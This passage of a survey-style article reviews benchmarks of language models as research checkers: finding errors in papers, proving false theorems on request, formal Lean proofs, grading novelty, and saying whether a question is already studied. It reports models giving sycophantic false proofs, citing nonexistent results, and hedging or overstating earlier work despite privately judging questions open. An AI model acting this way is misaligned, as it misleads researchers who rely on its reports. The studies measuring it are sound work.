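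The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of its reports were right (its precision). It found about 19 errors and raised almost 300 false alarms, or between three and four per paper. The count of false alarms may be slightly too high, because Son and colleagues treated any report that didn't match a known error as wrong, even though it could be a real mistake that nobody had noticed. After reviewing examples with experts, they thought this was very unlikely to have happened often.

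Newer models do much better on mathematics. Jayaram and colleagues took the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that had errors in equations or proofs, 29 errors in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) with a single prompt, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a paper about dual Banach spaces, Gemini with a single prompt accepted a false claim about a class of maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that exposed a fatal gap in the main theorem.

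The improvement since o3 is smaller than the gap between these figures. The 21.1% covers every type of error, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs when it had four attempts. The newer test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

Jayaram and colleagues argue that running one model call on each submission would have let the preprint server arXiv catch more than half of the errors in the papers they tested. That may be true, but they report no precision and every paper in their test had a known error, so the result doesn't show how often the model would wrongly report errors in sound papers. The AAAI-26 benchmark of planted weaknesses has the same gap.

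The base-rate problem is worse for single proof steps than for whole papers, because wrong steps are much rarer. Suppose ten papers each have 200 proof steps, and one of the 2,000 steps is wrong. If a critic flags wrong steps 90% of the time and correct steps 2% of the time, it will flag an average of 0.9 wrong steps and 40 correct ones, so only about 2% of the steps it flags will be wrong. One remedy is to run the critic several times and keep only the objections that appear in every run.

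| Runs that must agree | Chance of catching the wrong step | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40 | 2% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.016 | 98% |

These figures hold only if the runs err independently, but a model that misreads a symbol once will probably misread it again. Requiring agreement between runs would also have discarded most of the correct finds by the 2025 models on SPOT, because they rarely found the same error twice in eight runs.

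Asking the critic for a counterexample is often more practical. PAT gave one for the Banach space paper. An author can check a counterexample without trusting the critic, so a false alarm takes little time to dismiss. But a theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed, and then no counterexample exists.

### Requests to prove a false theorem

A model may also accept an error because the user presents it as fact. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They had a model turn each problem into a false but plausible theorem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined or discarded the results, leaving 501. For example, one original problem was to prove that a polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

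When told to prove the false theorems, GPT-5 produced a supposed proof for 28.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy. As evidence, they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried to in 97.7% of cases, so what it tried to prove depended on the request. But a student in an exam would do the same without wanting to flatter anyone, because exam questions are usually correct.

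Lack of ability also contributes. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. A model is therefore more likely to endorse a false claim when the mathematics is too hard for it, which is often when a user most needs help.

Telling models to check the statement before proving it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.4 percentage points, and other models' rates by less. Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers contained false proofs. The researchers drew 16 answers to each problem from two Qwen models and kept either the most or the least confident one. The best of these rules lowered the rate by only 6.4 points, and the others had little effect or raised it.

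Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, moved the test to research mathematics with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark drawn from new papers. In March 2026 they also tried neutral wording, asking models to decide whether a statement was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected 60.7% of the false statements. When asked to prove the same statements, it had earned only 13.8% of the available points. The two scores use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of the effect, but the neutral question clearly helped. Some bias towards accepting statements remained, since the model was more accurate on true statements, correctly accepting 81.3% of them.

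Outside mathematics, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) compares two ways of countering leading questions. Adding "Do not be sycophantic" to the prompt had uneven effects and sometimes increased the influence of the question's wording. Having models consider both the claim and its opposite before answering reduced that influence to near zero in most of them, though one overcorrected.

Current models give far fewer false proofs, even when the request is leading. In August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues made BrokenArXiv harder by using claims, such as conjectures, that some mathematicians had believed before a recent paper refuted them. GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 answers to the August set. It called the statement false in 77 answers and reported in the other 91 that it could not prove it.

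On this benchmark, a model earns full marks for recognising that a statement is false, two thirds for admitting that it has no proof, one third for proving a different statement without saying so, and nothing for a false proof. A model that always admitted it had no proof would score 66.7%. On the October set, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini had answered 83.0% of that month's research questions correctly, slightly more than Opus, so being very good at solving problems does not ensure that a model is reliable when it cannot solve one.

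The most useful test for interpreting a verdict compares a model's responses to true and false statements. Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove 53 false statements from September and the 53 corresponding true ones, twice each.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's answer | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 66% | 2% |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 32% | 46% |
| Rejects the statement | 2% | 52% |

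A claimed proof is about 35 times as likely when a statement is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, it would raise a conjecture's probability of being true from 5% to about 65%. Approval from the flattering chatbot in the earlier example, which approved 98% of unsound theories, would barely have raised the probability above 5%.

The factor of 35 is a rough estimate because it depends on two false proofs in 106 answers. If the true rate of false proofs were 5%, the factor would be 13. The team also did not check whether the claimed proofs of true statements were valid. In an earlier test, several models gave the correct value for a problem about directed graphs but justified it by citing published results that do not exist.

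### Errors in the experts' answers

GPT-6.1 Sol's two false proofs and two wrong rejections all came from one question. In all four answers, the model relied on a 1996 theorem that mathematicians had accepted for 30 years, until a new paper gave a counterexample.

Physicists found the opposite case, where the model was right and the experts were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a leading expert a day or less, and researchers in neighbouring fields much longer. One problem adapts a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. It took an author of the original paper about a day, and two weaker models failed by using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

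The team converted every answer to hard-to-guess numbers so that no LLM judge had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. The agents could run code and search the web, and each tried the set once.

| Agent | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. The one problem it missed, which no agent solved, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly declared two of the others impossible, so it can also be too negative.

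Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers as wrong. The team then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

When experts also make errors, a disagreement with them doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of problems and the experts are wrong on a different 4%. They disagree on 6% of the problems, and the model is right in two thirds of those cases. A grader who trusts the experts will report that the model is 94% accurate instead of 98%. A weaker model that is wrong on 40% of the problems would be wrong in most of its disagreements with the experts, so an answer key that is adequate for grading the weaker model can be misleading for the stronger one.

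The problem is worse for benchmarks that keep only the questions models fail. Dekoninck and colleagues assembled a set of very hard competition problems this way, and 12 of 24 late candidates had a flawed question or answer.

Checking only the disagreements also misses some errors. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Two independent calculations will rarely produce the same wrong number by chance, but both may use a wrong formula from the same paper. Some of the experts had also used AI tools for their solutions, so their answers were not fully independent of the models'.

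A researcher can use the same method on a single calculation by having a model solve the original problem without showing it the result, then comparing the two answers. A model that has not seen the result cannot simply agree with it. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or the question was ambiguous. Chandra and colleagues found such ambiguities in two of their own problems.

### What a formal proof settles

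A formal proof means that readers don't have to trust the expert or the model about the reasoning. A 2026 example is the "dying percolation conjecture", which Chandra and colleagues list among the open problems that AI agents have solved, and the proof has a Lean version.

The conjecture concerns an infinite grid of points in d dimensions, where each link between neighbouring points is kept with probability p, independently of the others. When p is below a critical value, p_c, the connected points form only finite clusters. Above p_c, an infinite cluster appears. The conjecture is that in every dimension from two upwards there is no infinite cluster exactly at p_c. In symbols, θ(p_c) = 0, where θ(p) is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in high dimensions, but not in three.

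If Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to search it for a missing case or a reversed inequality, unless the checker itself is faulty. Lean's acceptance is a much stronger verdict than a clean report from PAT, because PAT may have missed an error.

Somebody still has to read the definitions. Suppose an author meant to define p_c as the lower limit of the values of p for which θ(p) is greater than 0, but typed 1 instead of 0. No probability is greater than 1, so no value of p qualifies. Lean's standard library assigns 0 to the lower limit of an empty set, so the formal p_c would be 0. With p = 0 there are no links, so θ(0) = 0, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that looks exactly like the conjecture but is unrelated to it.

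The conditions matter as much as the definitions. A formal statement that omitted the condition that d is at least two would be false, because on a line, where d = 1, one missing link on each side cuts a point off, so p_c and θ(1) are both 1. An expert can check such details in a page or so of definitions, which is far less work than refereeing a long proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues build this check into ArXivLean, a benchmark in which models must write Lean proofs of results from recent papers. A person experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with the claim in the paper. A program called Comparator then checks that the model has proved that statement without changing its meaning. This rules out substituting a different statement without saying so, which loses models points on BrokenArXiv.

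Formal verdicts are still hard to get for much of mathematics. On the 53 statements in the September 2026 edition, Opus 5.5 succeeded 47.2% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. Reviewers kept only statements whose proofs seemed reasonable to formalize, and models score near zero without that selection. A failed attempt is not evidence that a statement is false, because the proof may depend on results nobody has yet written in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest giving models both an open statement and its negation, so a proof of either would settle the question.

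Lean also checks old and trivial results the same way as important new ones. It would accept a proof of the conjecture in two dimensions, which probabilists have known since 1980, just as it would accept a proof in three.

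## Grading how novel an idea is

A proof checker cannot determine whether a result is new, so judging novelty requires knowledge of the literature. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), Schopf and Färber tested whether language models can judge novelty. They built RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 research ideas, each graded from 1 to 5 for novelty based on expert reviews.

### Ideas and grades from conference reviews

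Having experts invent ideas and other experts grade them is expensive, and earlier collections made this way had only about 50 ideas. Schopf and Färber instead used papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers gave separate novelty scores for the technical and empirical contributions. They began with 6,410 papers, most with about three reviewers, and discarded any on which two scores differed by more than a point, leaving 3,535. They then averaged each paper's scores and sorted the averages into five grades.

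A language model then reduced each paper to a problem, an objective and a proposed solution, and merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation of the grade. Schopf and Färber kept an idea only if they found at least five related papers and the idea or those papers' abstracts supported every point in the explanation. Each remaining idea comes with the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that its authors cited.

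| Grade | Meaning | All ideas | Test ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every aspect exists in earlier work | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | A minor variation of existing work | 299 | 60 |
| 3 | Known approaches in a new combination or context, or an incremental update | 436 | 87 |
| 4 | New aspects that existing work lacks | 403 | 81 |
| 5 | Highly innovative, and may open new directions | 168 | 34 |

The reviewers scored the papers on the conference's own scale, and Schopf and Färber added these descriptions afterwards. The original scores also covered significance, which the descriptions of the lower grades leave out. A model that follows the descriptions closely can therefore give a grade that doesn't match the reviewers' scores because of where the cutoff between two grades happens to fall, or because the reviewers found a new idea unimportant.

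### Familiar reasons and wrong grades

Seven models received each test idea with its related papers and the five descriptions, then wrote a grade and a short justification. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 9.5 out of 100 for Llama-3.3-70B to 17.2 for GPT-5. The models mostly gave 3s and 4s, and none correctly gave a 1 to any idea. In August 2026 Schopf and colleagues reported results for six more models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which scored between 15.1 and 17.1.

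The models' justifications were much better than their grades. Schopf and Färber had GPT-4.1 compare the justifications with the reviewers' explanations. Across the seven models, the justifications included 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75% to 86% of their points about what was new. Less than 5% of the models' points lacked support in the idea or the related papers.

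Claude Opus 4.5 showed the mismatch at both ends of the scale. One idea was to use neural networks to learn Green's functions, which describe how a physical system responds to a disturbance at a single point. Reviewers considered this already known, and its grade was 1. Claude also wrote that the core components were well established, but gave the idea a 3. Another idea, graded 5, linked disagreement among a group of models to how well they perform on new data. Claude noted that earlier work did not explicitly make this connection, but gave the idea a 4.

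Covering the reviewers' reasons is less impressive given that the models listed many more points than the reviewers did. A model that lists most of the similarities and differences between an idea and 25 papers will include the ones that decided the grade, even if it can't identify them as the deciding ones. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 had the same weakness, since they listed many accurate criticisms but did little to distinguish the important ones.

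All 13 models scored lower than a judge would by handing out grades at random in the right proportions. If a share b of the ideas deserve a particular grade, that judge's precision and recall for the grade are both about b, and so is F1. The five shares add up to 1, so the judge's average F1 is about 0.2, or 20 on the 100-point scale.

The models may still be able to judge novelty to some degree, because macro-F1 heavily penalises a judge who never uses some of the grades. As with the ACL ratings, the average distance from the correct grade is no better a measure. A judge who gave every test idea a 3 would be off by only 0.86 grades on average, less than any of the first seven models.

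Another benchmark, *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports the general finding. It compared models' written assessments with expert ones on 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews from a language processing conference. The paper concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty, and that models fine-tuned for the task often fail to follow instructions.

### Reading a grade from a model's hidden state

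Schopf and colleagues suspected that models reach better judgements than they write down. Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, tries to recover those judgements in three steps.

1. Think: the model receives the idea, the related papers and the descriptions of the five grades without their numbers. It reasons in words about how the idea compares with the papers. Leaving out the numbers is meant to keep it from fixing on a score too early.
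2. Probe: a program stops the model at the end of its reasoning. At that point the network's last layer contains a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which the model would normally compute its next word. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, turns this list into a grade.
3. Respond: the program adds the description of that grade to the model's text. The model continues from there and writes a justification that follows from the grade.

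The classifier calculates wₖ·h + bₖ for each grade k, where h is the hidden state, and picks the grade with the highest value. It learns the weights wₖ and bₖ from ideas with known grades. The language model does not change, so training takes little compute and can run on an ordinary processor.

The team tested nine open-weight models, since outsiders can't read the hidden states of Claude or GPT-5.4. On every model, Think-Probe-Respond scored higher than all the alternatives, beating the best one by an average of 22.3%. The alternatives included several prompts and fine-tuning the model itself on graded ideas. Larger models did not always score higher. Gemma-3-4B scored 24.4, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 20.6.

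| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives a 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| Random grades in the right proportions | about 20 | about 1.2 |
| First seven models, asked for a grade | 9.5–17.2 | 0.93–1.04 |
| Six more models, asked for a grade | 15.1–17.1 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Think-Probe-Respond, nine models | 20.0–25.2 | 1.0–1.1 |

Most of the nine models also used the whole scale. Gemma-3-27B, the best of them, had an F1 of 18.2 for grade 1 and 25.4 for grade 5, while almost every model asked directly for a grade scored 0 on both. But the best macro-F1 was only about five points above random grading, and the worst was no better than random. The test set has 15 ideas at grade 1, so a few lucky guesses can noticeably shift the average.

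Schopf and colleagues interpret the improvement as a gap between a model's internal judgement and its written answer. The hidden state clearly contained some information about the grade that was missing from the written answer. To see when this information appears, they read hidden states at different points in the text. Averaged over the nine models, the macro-F1 was 20.0 at the first word of the reasoning, about 19 through most of the reasoning, 22.3 at its last word and 18.2 at the end of the written answer. The peak at the end of the reasoning fits their explanation, but the flat scores before it do not suggest a judgement that builds up steadily. They compared these points on the test ideas, so choosing the best one may have slightly inflated the method's score.

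Information in a model's hidden state can also predict a grade without being a judgement of novelty. The classifier was trained on graded examples, which the model prompted directly for a grade did not have. It could have learned the cutoffs between grades, or that reviewers favoured certain topics. Fine-tuning on graded examples did worse, so the examples alone don't explain the result, but a classifier can use information in the hidden state that the model would not use as a reason for a grade.

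### Papers that models remember

One such clue is a paper's fame. The papers behind RINoBench have been public for years, and in November 2026 *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether current models could recall them. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had to name a work that matched each idea, without a search tool or a list of papers. An idea counted as recognised if the named work was missing from the idea's own references and dated from the submission year or later. In a sample of 150 ideas, the models recognised 72% of those graded 5 and 33% of those graded 1. Some of these may be false matches, because a different paper can also pass this check.

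Original papers tend to become well known, so a classifier can predict a high grade from familiarity. That wouldn't work for a new idea, which no model has seen. Zyskind tested four models from the Think-Probe-Respond study, and they recognised only 13% of the ideas. Memory therefore probably matters less in that study, but the test cannot show how much memory added to the published scores.

Memory can also count against an idea. Zyskind asked the six current models whether each idea had already been studied, telling them to answer as of the original submission deadline. They said yes for 58% of the ideas with a grade of 5 and 28% of those with a grade of 1, perhaps because they remembered the very paper that the idea came from. (Models also make new questions sound old when they have no such memory, which is Zyskind's main finding.)

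The models' ability to rank ideas seems to depend less on memory. When they graded the ideas with Think-Probe-Respond's five descriptions, their grades separated ideas that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 from those graded 1 or 2 with an AUC of 0.68. The AUC was 0.67 for recognised ideas and 0.68 for the others. If the models relied mostly on familiarity, they should have ranked unrecognised ideas much less well. An AUC of 0.68 is still modest. Given one idea from each group, the models would put the two in the wrong order about a third of the time, even though the reviewers' grades were at least two points apart.

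Zyskind then showed that hidden states are not needed to match Think-Probe-Respond's scores. The alternative uses only what models write. Six models each grade an idea, and the method also takes three sets of stated probabilities for the five grades. Each set gives an expected grade:

expected grade = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

The expected grade can separate two ideas that would both receive a 3. If a model puts 70% on grade 3 and 30% on grade 2, the expected grade is 2.7. If the 30% is on grade 4 instead, the expected grade is 3.3. The method puts all nine numbers on a common scale, averages them, and uses four cutoffs to turn the average into a grade. It learns the cutoffs from 215 graded ideas.

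This predictor scored 24.3 on the test ideas, or 21.8 without the expected grades. The six models' own grades scored between 16.7 and 20.3, and no model gave any idea a 5. So part of what looked like a hidden judgement may just be a tendency to grade toward the middle, which a user can correct by averaging several answers and moving the boundaries between grades.

Hidden states may still contain information that the written output lacks. Zyskind fitted a similar predictor to the written output of single models from the earlier study. For Qwen3-32B, it scored 21.0, almost the same as Think-Probe-Respond's 21.1, but for Gemma-3-27B it scored 12.7, compared with Think-Probe-Respond's 25.2. Memory also complicates the comparison, because the current models behind the score of 24.3 recognise more of the papers.

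### Reversing verdicts by changing the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) avoided old papers by using submissions to ICLR 2026. Its six judges were three Claude models and three GPT models that newer ones have since replaced. The training data of all six ended before the submission deadline.

ICLR no longer publishes novelty scores, so the team took its labels from the text of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages in which a reviewer called the contribution original or unoriginal, and a human annotator agreed with 47 of 50 of its readings. An idea counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its paper was accepted with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel ideas met the opposite conditions. This gave 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas, each presented as an abstract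 with the experimental results removed.

The team also included AI-written ideas, since developers of research agents often use such judges to choose among them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas in a single attempt with no access to the literature, and assumed that each was less novel than the human idea paired with it. To check this assumption, a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs without being told which ideas were AI-written. In 25 of these pairs, a strong judge had chosen the AI-written idea or failed to decide. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the AI-written ideas novel. Even with agreement on all 30 pairs, the labels could be wrong in up to about 10% of such difficult pairs, and the professor may have recognised the model's writing style.

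With the standard prompt, the judges picked the more novel of two human ideas in 74% to 84% of pairs. When one idea was written by a human and the other by an AI, they were right in 40% to 86% of pairs. Each verdict combined six answers, three with the ideas in each order, and a tie counted as wrong.

The team then changed the prompt. In one version, they told the judge that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI-written idea, GPT-5.4 was right 93.5% of the time with the first version and 40.9% with the second. Its verdicts differed between the versions on 55.8% of the pairs, and on each of those pairs one verdict must be wrong, whether or not the labels are correct.

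The second question leaves the standard of novelty open. A judge giving its own opinion might credit an idea that merely sounds new, which a judge predicting reviewers might discount. The study doesn't establish the cause of the effect, which depended on the judge. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and GPT-5.4 by only about 7. Tests on human papers alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, but it failed on AI-written ideas.

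Prompt changes also affected verdicts on single ideas. Removing a warning against giving credit for trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on human ideas by 10 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 7. Random guessing scores about 50, since there are only two possible verdicts. Comparing two ideas helped the models in Bao and colleagues' study. Here, it gave steadier verdicts than judging one idea at a time, but only when people had written both ideas.

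More reasoning did not reliably help. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced the judges' performance by at most 7 points and usually made little difference, and GPT-5.4 judged single ideas better with less reasoning. A user with one idea can at least test how fragile a verdict is by asking for it in several wordings. If the answer changes, the first one deserves little weight.

### Searching the literature before judging

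The judges in most of these tests relied on memory or on papers that someone else had chosen. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the Idea Novelty Checker, that finds the closest earlier work itself. It searches for keywords and for passages that resemble the whole idea, then keeps the 100 papers whose content is closest. A language model reranks these by whether they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. GPT-4o then compares the idea with the top ten and decides whether it is novel, guided by 15 examples that experts had labelled.

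The checker was right on 81% of 32 test ideas, compared with 68% for a plain prompt and 78% for the prompt from another system, AI Researcher. The difference between 81% and 78% is one idea. The two experts who labelled the test ideas had also labelled the examples that guide the checker, so it may have learned their particular view of novelty.

A second experiment suggests that the choice of one or two papers can decide the verdict. Shahid and colleagues used 58 ideas that were not novel, 45 of them taken from published papers. The full system recognised 90% of the ideas as not novel. When they replaced the reranking step with one based on general relevance, the rate fell to 14%, although on average eight of the ten papers stayed the same. Since none of the ideas were novel, the test can't show how often the system wrongly dismisses a new one.

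Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, went further and modelled their system on how reviewers argue about novelty. It works in three stages:

- The system extracts the main content of a submission, including the sentences in which the authors discuss earlier work.
- It gathers the papers that the authors cited and others that they did not, then selects the 20 most relevant.
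- GPT-4.1 summarises the methods, problems and claims of those papers, checks each contribution the authors claim against them, and writes an assessment.

On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed 62.8% of the time. Most of the improvement over a naive prompt came from more detailed instructions, which raised agreement with reviewers from 24.7% to 71.5% before the team added summaries of related work.

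A system can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement. Suppose that reviewers conclude "novel enough" three quarters of the time, regardless of the paper. Two reviewers will agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, while a system that always gives that verdict will agree with a reviewer in 75%. Afzal and colleagues' system does more than repeat one verdict, because it also matches many of the reviewers' reasons. But it leans towards approval. Its conclusion was more favourable than the reviewer's in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%.

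The team had also used the same 182 papers to design the prompt, and GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, condensed the human reviews and judged whether the two agreed. A separate check with three doctoral students gave a less one-sided result. They preferred the system's assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie.

Independent tests of literature search have been less encouraging. Sternlicht and colleagues ran the Idea Novelty Checker and a similar tool on their ICLR 2026 ideas, using newer models. Their cheapest prompt without a search beat both tools by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1 and cost up to 32 times less. This may be partly because the checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in even one respect, such as its evaluation, whereas Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference.

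Giving the judge models five relevant abstracts improved their accuracy by at most 16 points, and often not at all. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, did no better than several judges with five abstracts. Even finding the right paper may not be enough. Zyskind took 20 submissions that reviewers had rated low in novelty and added to each a close earlier paper that a reviewer had cited but the authors had omitted. Only three of the 40 grades from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed, each from 3 to 2.

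Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 gave a correct verdict without the abstracts but a wrong one with them. When an idea was novel, the model often matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the whole as a straightforward synthesis, even when reviewers had praised the combination as new. It had correctly rejected AI-written ideas from its own knowledge, but called them novel after finding that none of the five papers covered the whole idea. The team suspects that its prompt encouraged this second mistake by telling the model to assess novelty in relation to the papers provided.

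## Asking whether a question has already been studied

Before starting a project, a researcher usually wants to know whether anyone has already done it, which is a narrower question than how novel the idea is. Zyskind's main experiment tests how well current models answer whether a project has already been done. The models can usually identify a research question as open, but their ordinary answers make it sound partly answered.

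### Two answers from the same evidence

Zyskind took 40 research questions from the abstracts of the highest-rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). The papers became public no earlier than July 2026, after the models were trained, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is the main evidence that the questions were open. Each model could search only for papers from before the submission deadline, excluding the paper that answered the question.

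The models answered each question twice, in separate sessions. In the first, a user who was about to start a project asked whether the question had "already been studied". In the second, the model received the papers it had found for the first answer and had to say whether the question had been studied, yes or no, and give a probability that it had. Two other models then labelled the first answer as studied, hedged or open. An answer counted as open only if it stated plainly that nobody had studied the question and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. If it called the question open but described related papers as having done most of the research, it counted as hedged.

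The reporting gap compares the two:

reporting gap = 100 × (share of questions judged unstudied − share plainly called open)

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions unstudied (98%) but plainly called only three of them open (8%), a gap of 90 percentage points.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
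| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 points |

One question was whether a model can predict, from a handful of someone's past decisions, what personal information they will share. Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", and cited a paper on simulating privacy decisions. That paper tested other settings and used far more of each user's history. When Sol had to choose yes or no, it answered no and gave a 30% probability that the question had already been studied.

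A model that always answered no would also score 100% on these 40 questions, because all of them were open. Zyskind therefore built a second set that included studied questions. It consists of "ladders", each starting with a question that a published paper answers. Zyskind made new versions of that question by changing one core part, such as the method or the outcome, changing two parts, or moving the question to a distant field. A new version was kept only if searches found no paper that answered it. The six systems' yes-or-no judgements were 89% to 99% accurate on a sample of these questions and some about invented entities, with studied and open questions given equal weight.

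The hedging is also one-sided. When the models had the paper that answered a studied ladder question, 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers plainly said that the question had been studied.

The gap depends partly on the form of the two requests. If a model judges that earlier work covers all but one part of a question, it can explain the overlap in the first session but has to answer no in the second. Hedging would then be the better answer, since a researcher needs to know about close work. Whether the models hedged too much depends on whether they described the earlier papers correctly.

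### Overstated descriptions of cited papers

To check the descriptions, Zyskind graded how much of a question each cited paper covered, from 0 for unrelated work to 4 for a full answer. A paper that differed from the question in one core part got a 3, and one that differed in several got a 2. If a model's answer implied a grade of 3 or 4, Zyskind called the answer a near-match claim. The claim was wrong if an independent check gave the paper a 2 or less.

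On the COLM questions, 34 of the 43 near-match claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of those 34. Astra did the independent grading, so its errors could have affected the count, but the other systems also rejected 25 of the 28 wrong claims made by models other than Astra.

These errors mattered most when little close work existed. On every rung of the ladders, Astra, Luna and Sonnet described 18% to 24% of the papers graded 2 as near matches. Suppose a model cites 100 such papers and calls 20 of them near matches. If it also correctly identifies 80 close papers, a fifth of its near-match claims are wrong, but if there are only five close papers to identify, four fifths are wrong. Researchers should therefore be less trusting of an assistant's claim that some paper nearly answers a question when the question is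 newer.

Most of the errors on the ladders concerned the published paper that Zyskind had built the question from. Among papers that differed from the question in several core parts, the models called this source paper a near match 48% of the time and other papers 6% of the time. They seem to have treated a paper that resembled the question as one that answered it.

### The closest paper and the remembered one

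Zyskind then changed the evidence while keeping the question the same. Each open ladder question came with its source paper and three others on the same topic. Replacing the source paper with another paper on that topic cut the share of hedged answers across the six systems from 61% to 33%. The models' separate judgements were already right in 97% of cases with the source paper present, so the source paper had mostly affected how they described the question's status.

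Replacing the paper cut hedging by about 50 points for each OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, hedging fell by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's models remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, hedging fell by 47 points when the model did not remember the replaced paper and by 14 when it did. When the list contained only topical papers, 81% of the answers that still named the missing paper were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

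The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the COLM questions. Removing the closest paper from the list reduced hedging by about 12 points more than removing a less related one. This result is less certain because rerunning the same full-list prompt changed the hedging rate by almost 7 points.

An assistant may also imply that a question has been studied because the question sounds plausible. Zyskind made open questions by putting real terms into a fixed template, and some questions combined terms that rarely or never appear together in published papers. The models implied some earlier study for 1% of the nonsensical questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones, although in separate judgements they called at least 98% of each group unstudied. Assistants are therefore most likely to describe a question as partly studied when it is plausible, and plausible questions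 are the ones most worth pursuing.

Using more capable models doesn't solve the problem. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and found that those scoring higher on a public capability index made more accurate judgements (a correlation of 0.65) but had larger reporting gaps (0.81). Part of the second correlation follows from the first, because a weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied has a small or even negative gap. But the share of COLM questions that models plainly called open also fell as capability rose (−0.75). More capable models also remember more papers, but allowing for this barely changed the relation between capability and the gap.

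### Novelty grades and probabilities of earlier study

Asking for a novelty grade does not solve the problem either. Zyskind gave models 40 studied ladder questions and an open version of each. Both versions came with the same four papers on the topic, which did not include the paper that answered the studied question. The models graded novelty from 1 to 5 and separately gave the probability that the question had already been studied. Averaged over the six systems, the grades distinguished studied from open questions with an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, while the probabilities reached 0.84.

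Astra's results under different lists of papers suggest why.

| Question and papers supplied | Plainly called studied | Hedged | Plainly called open | Judged studied | Average novelty grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
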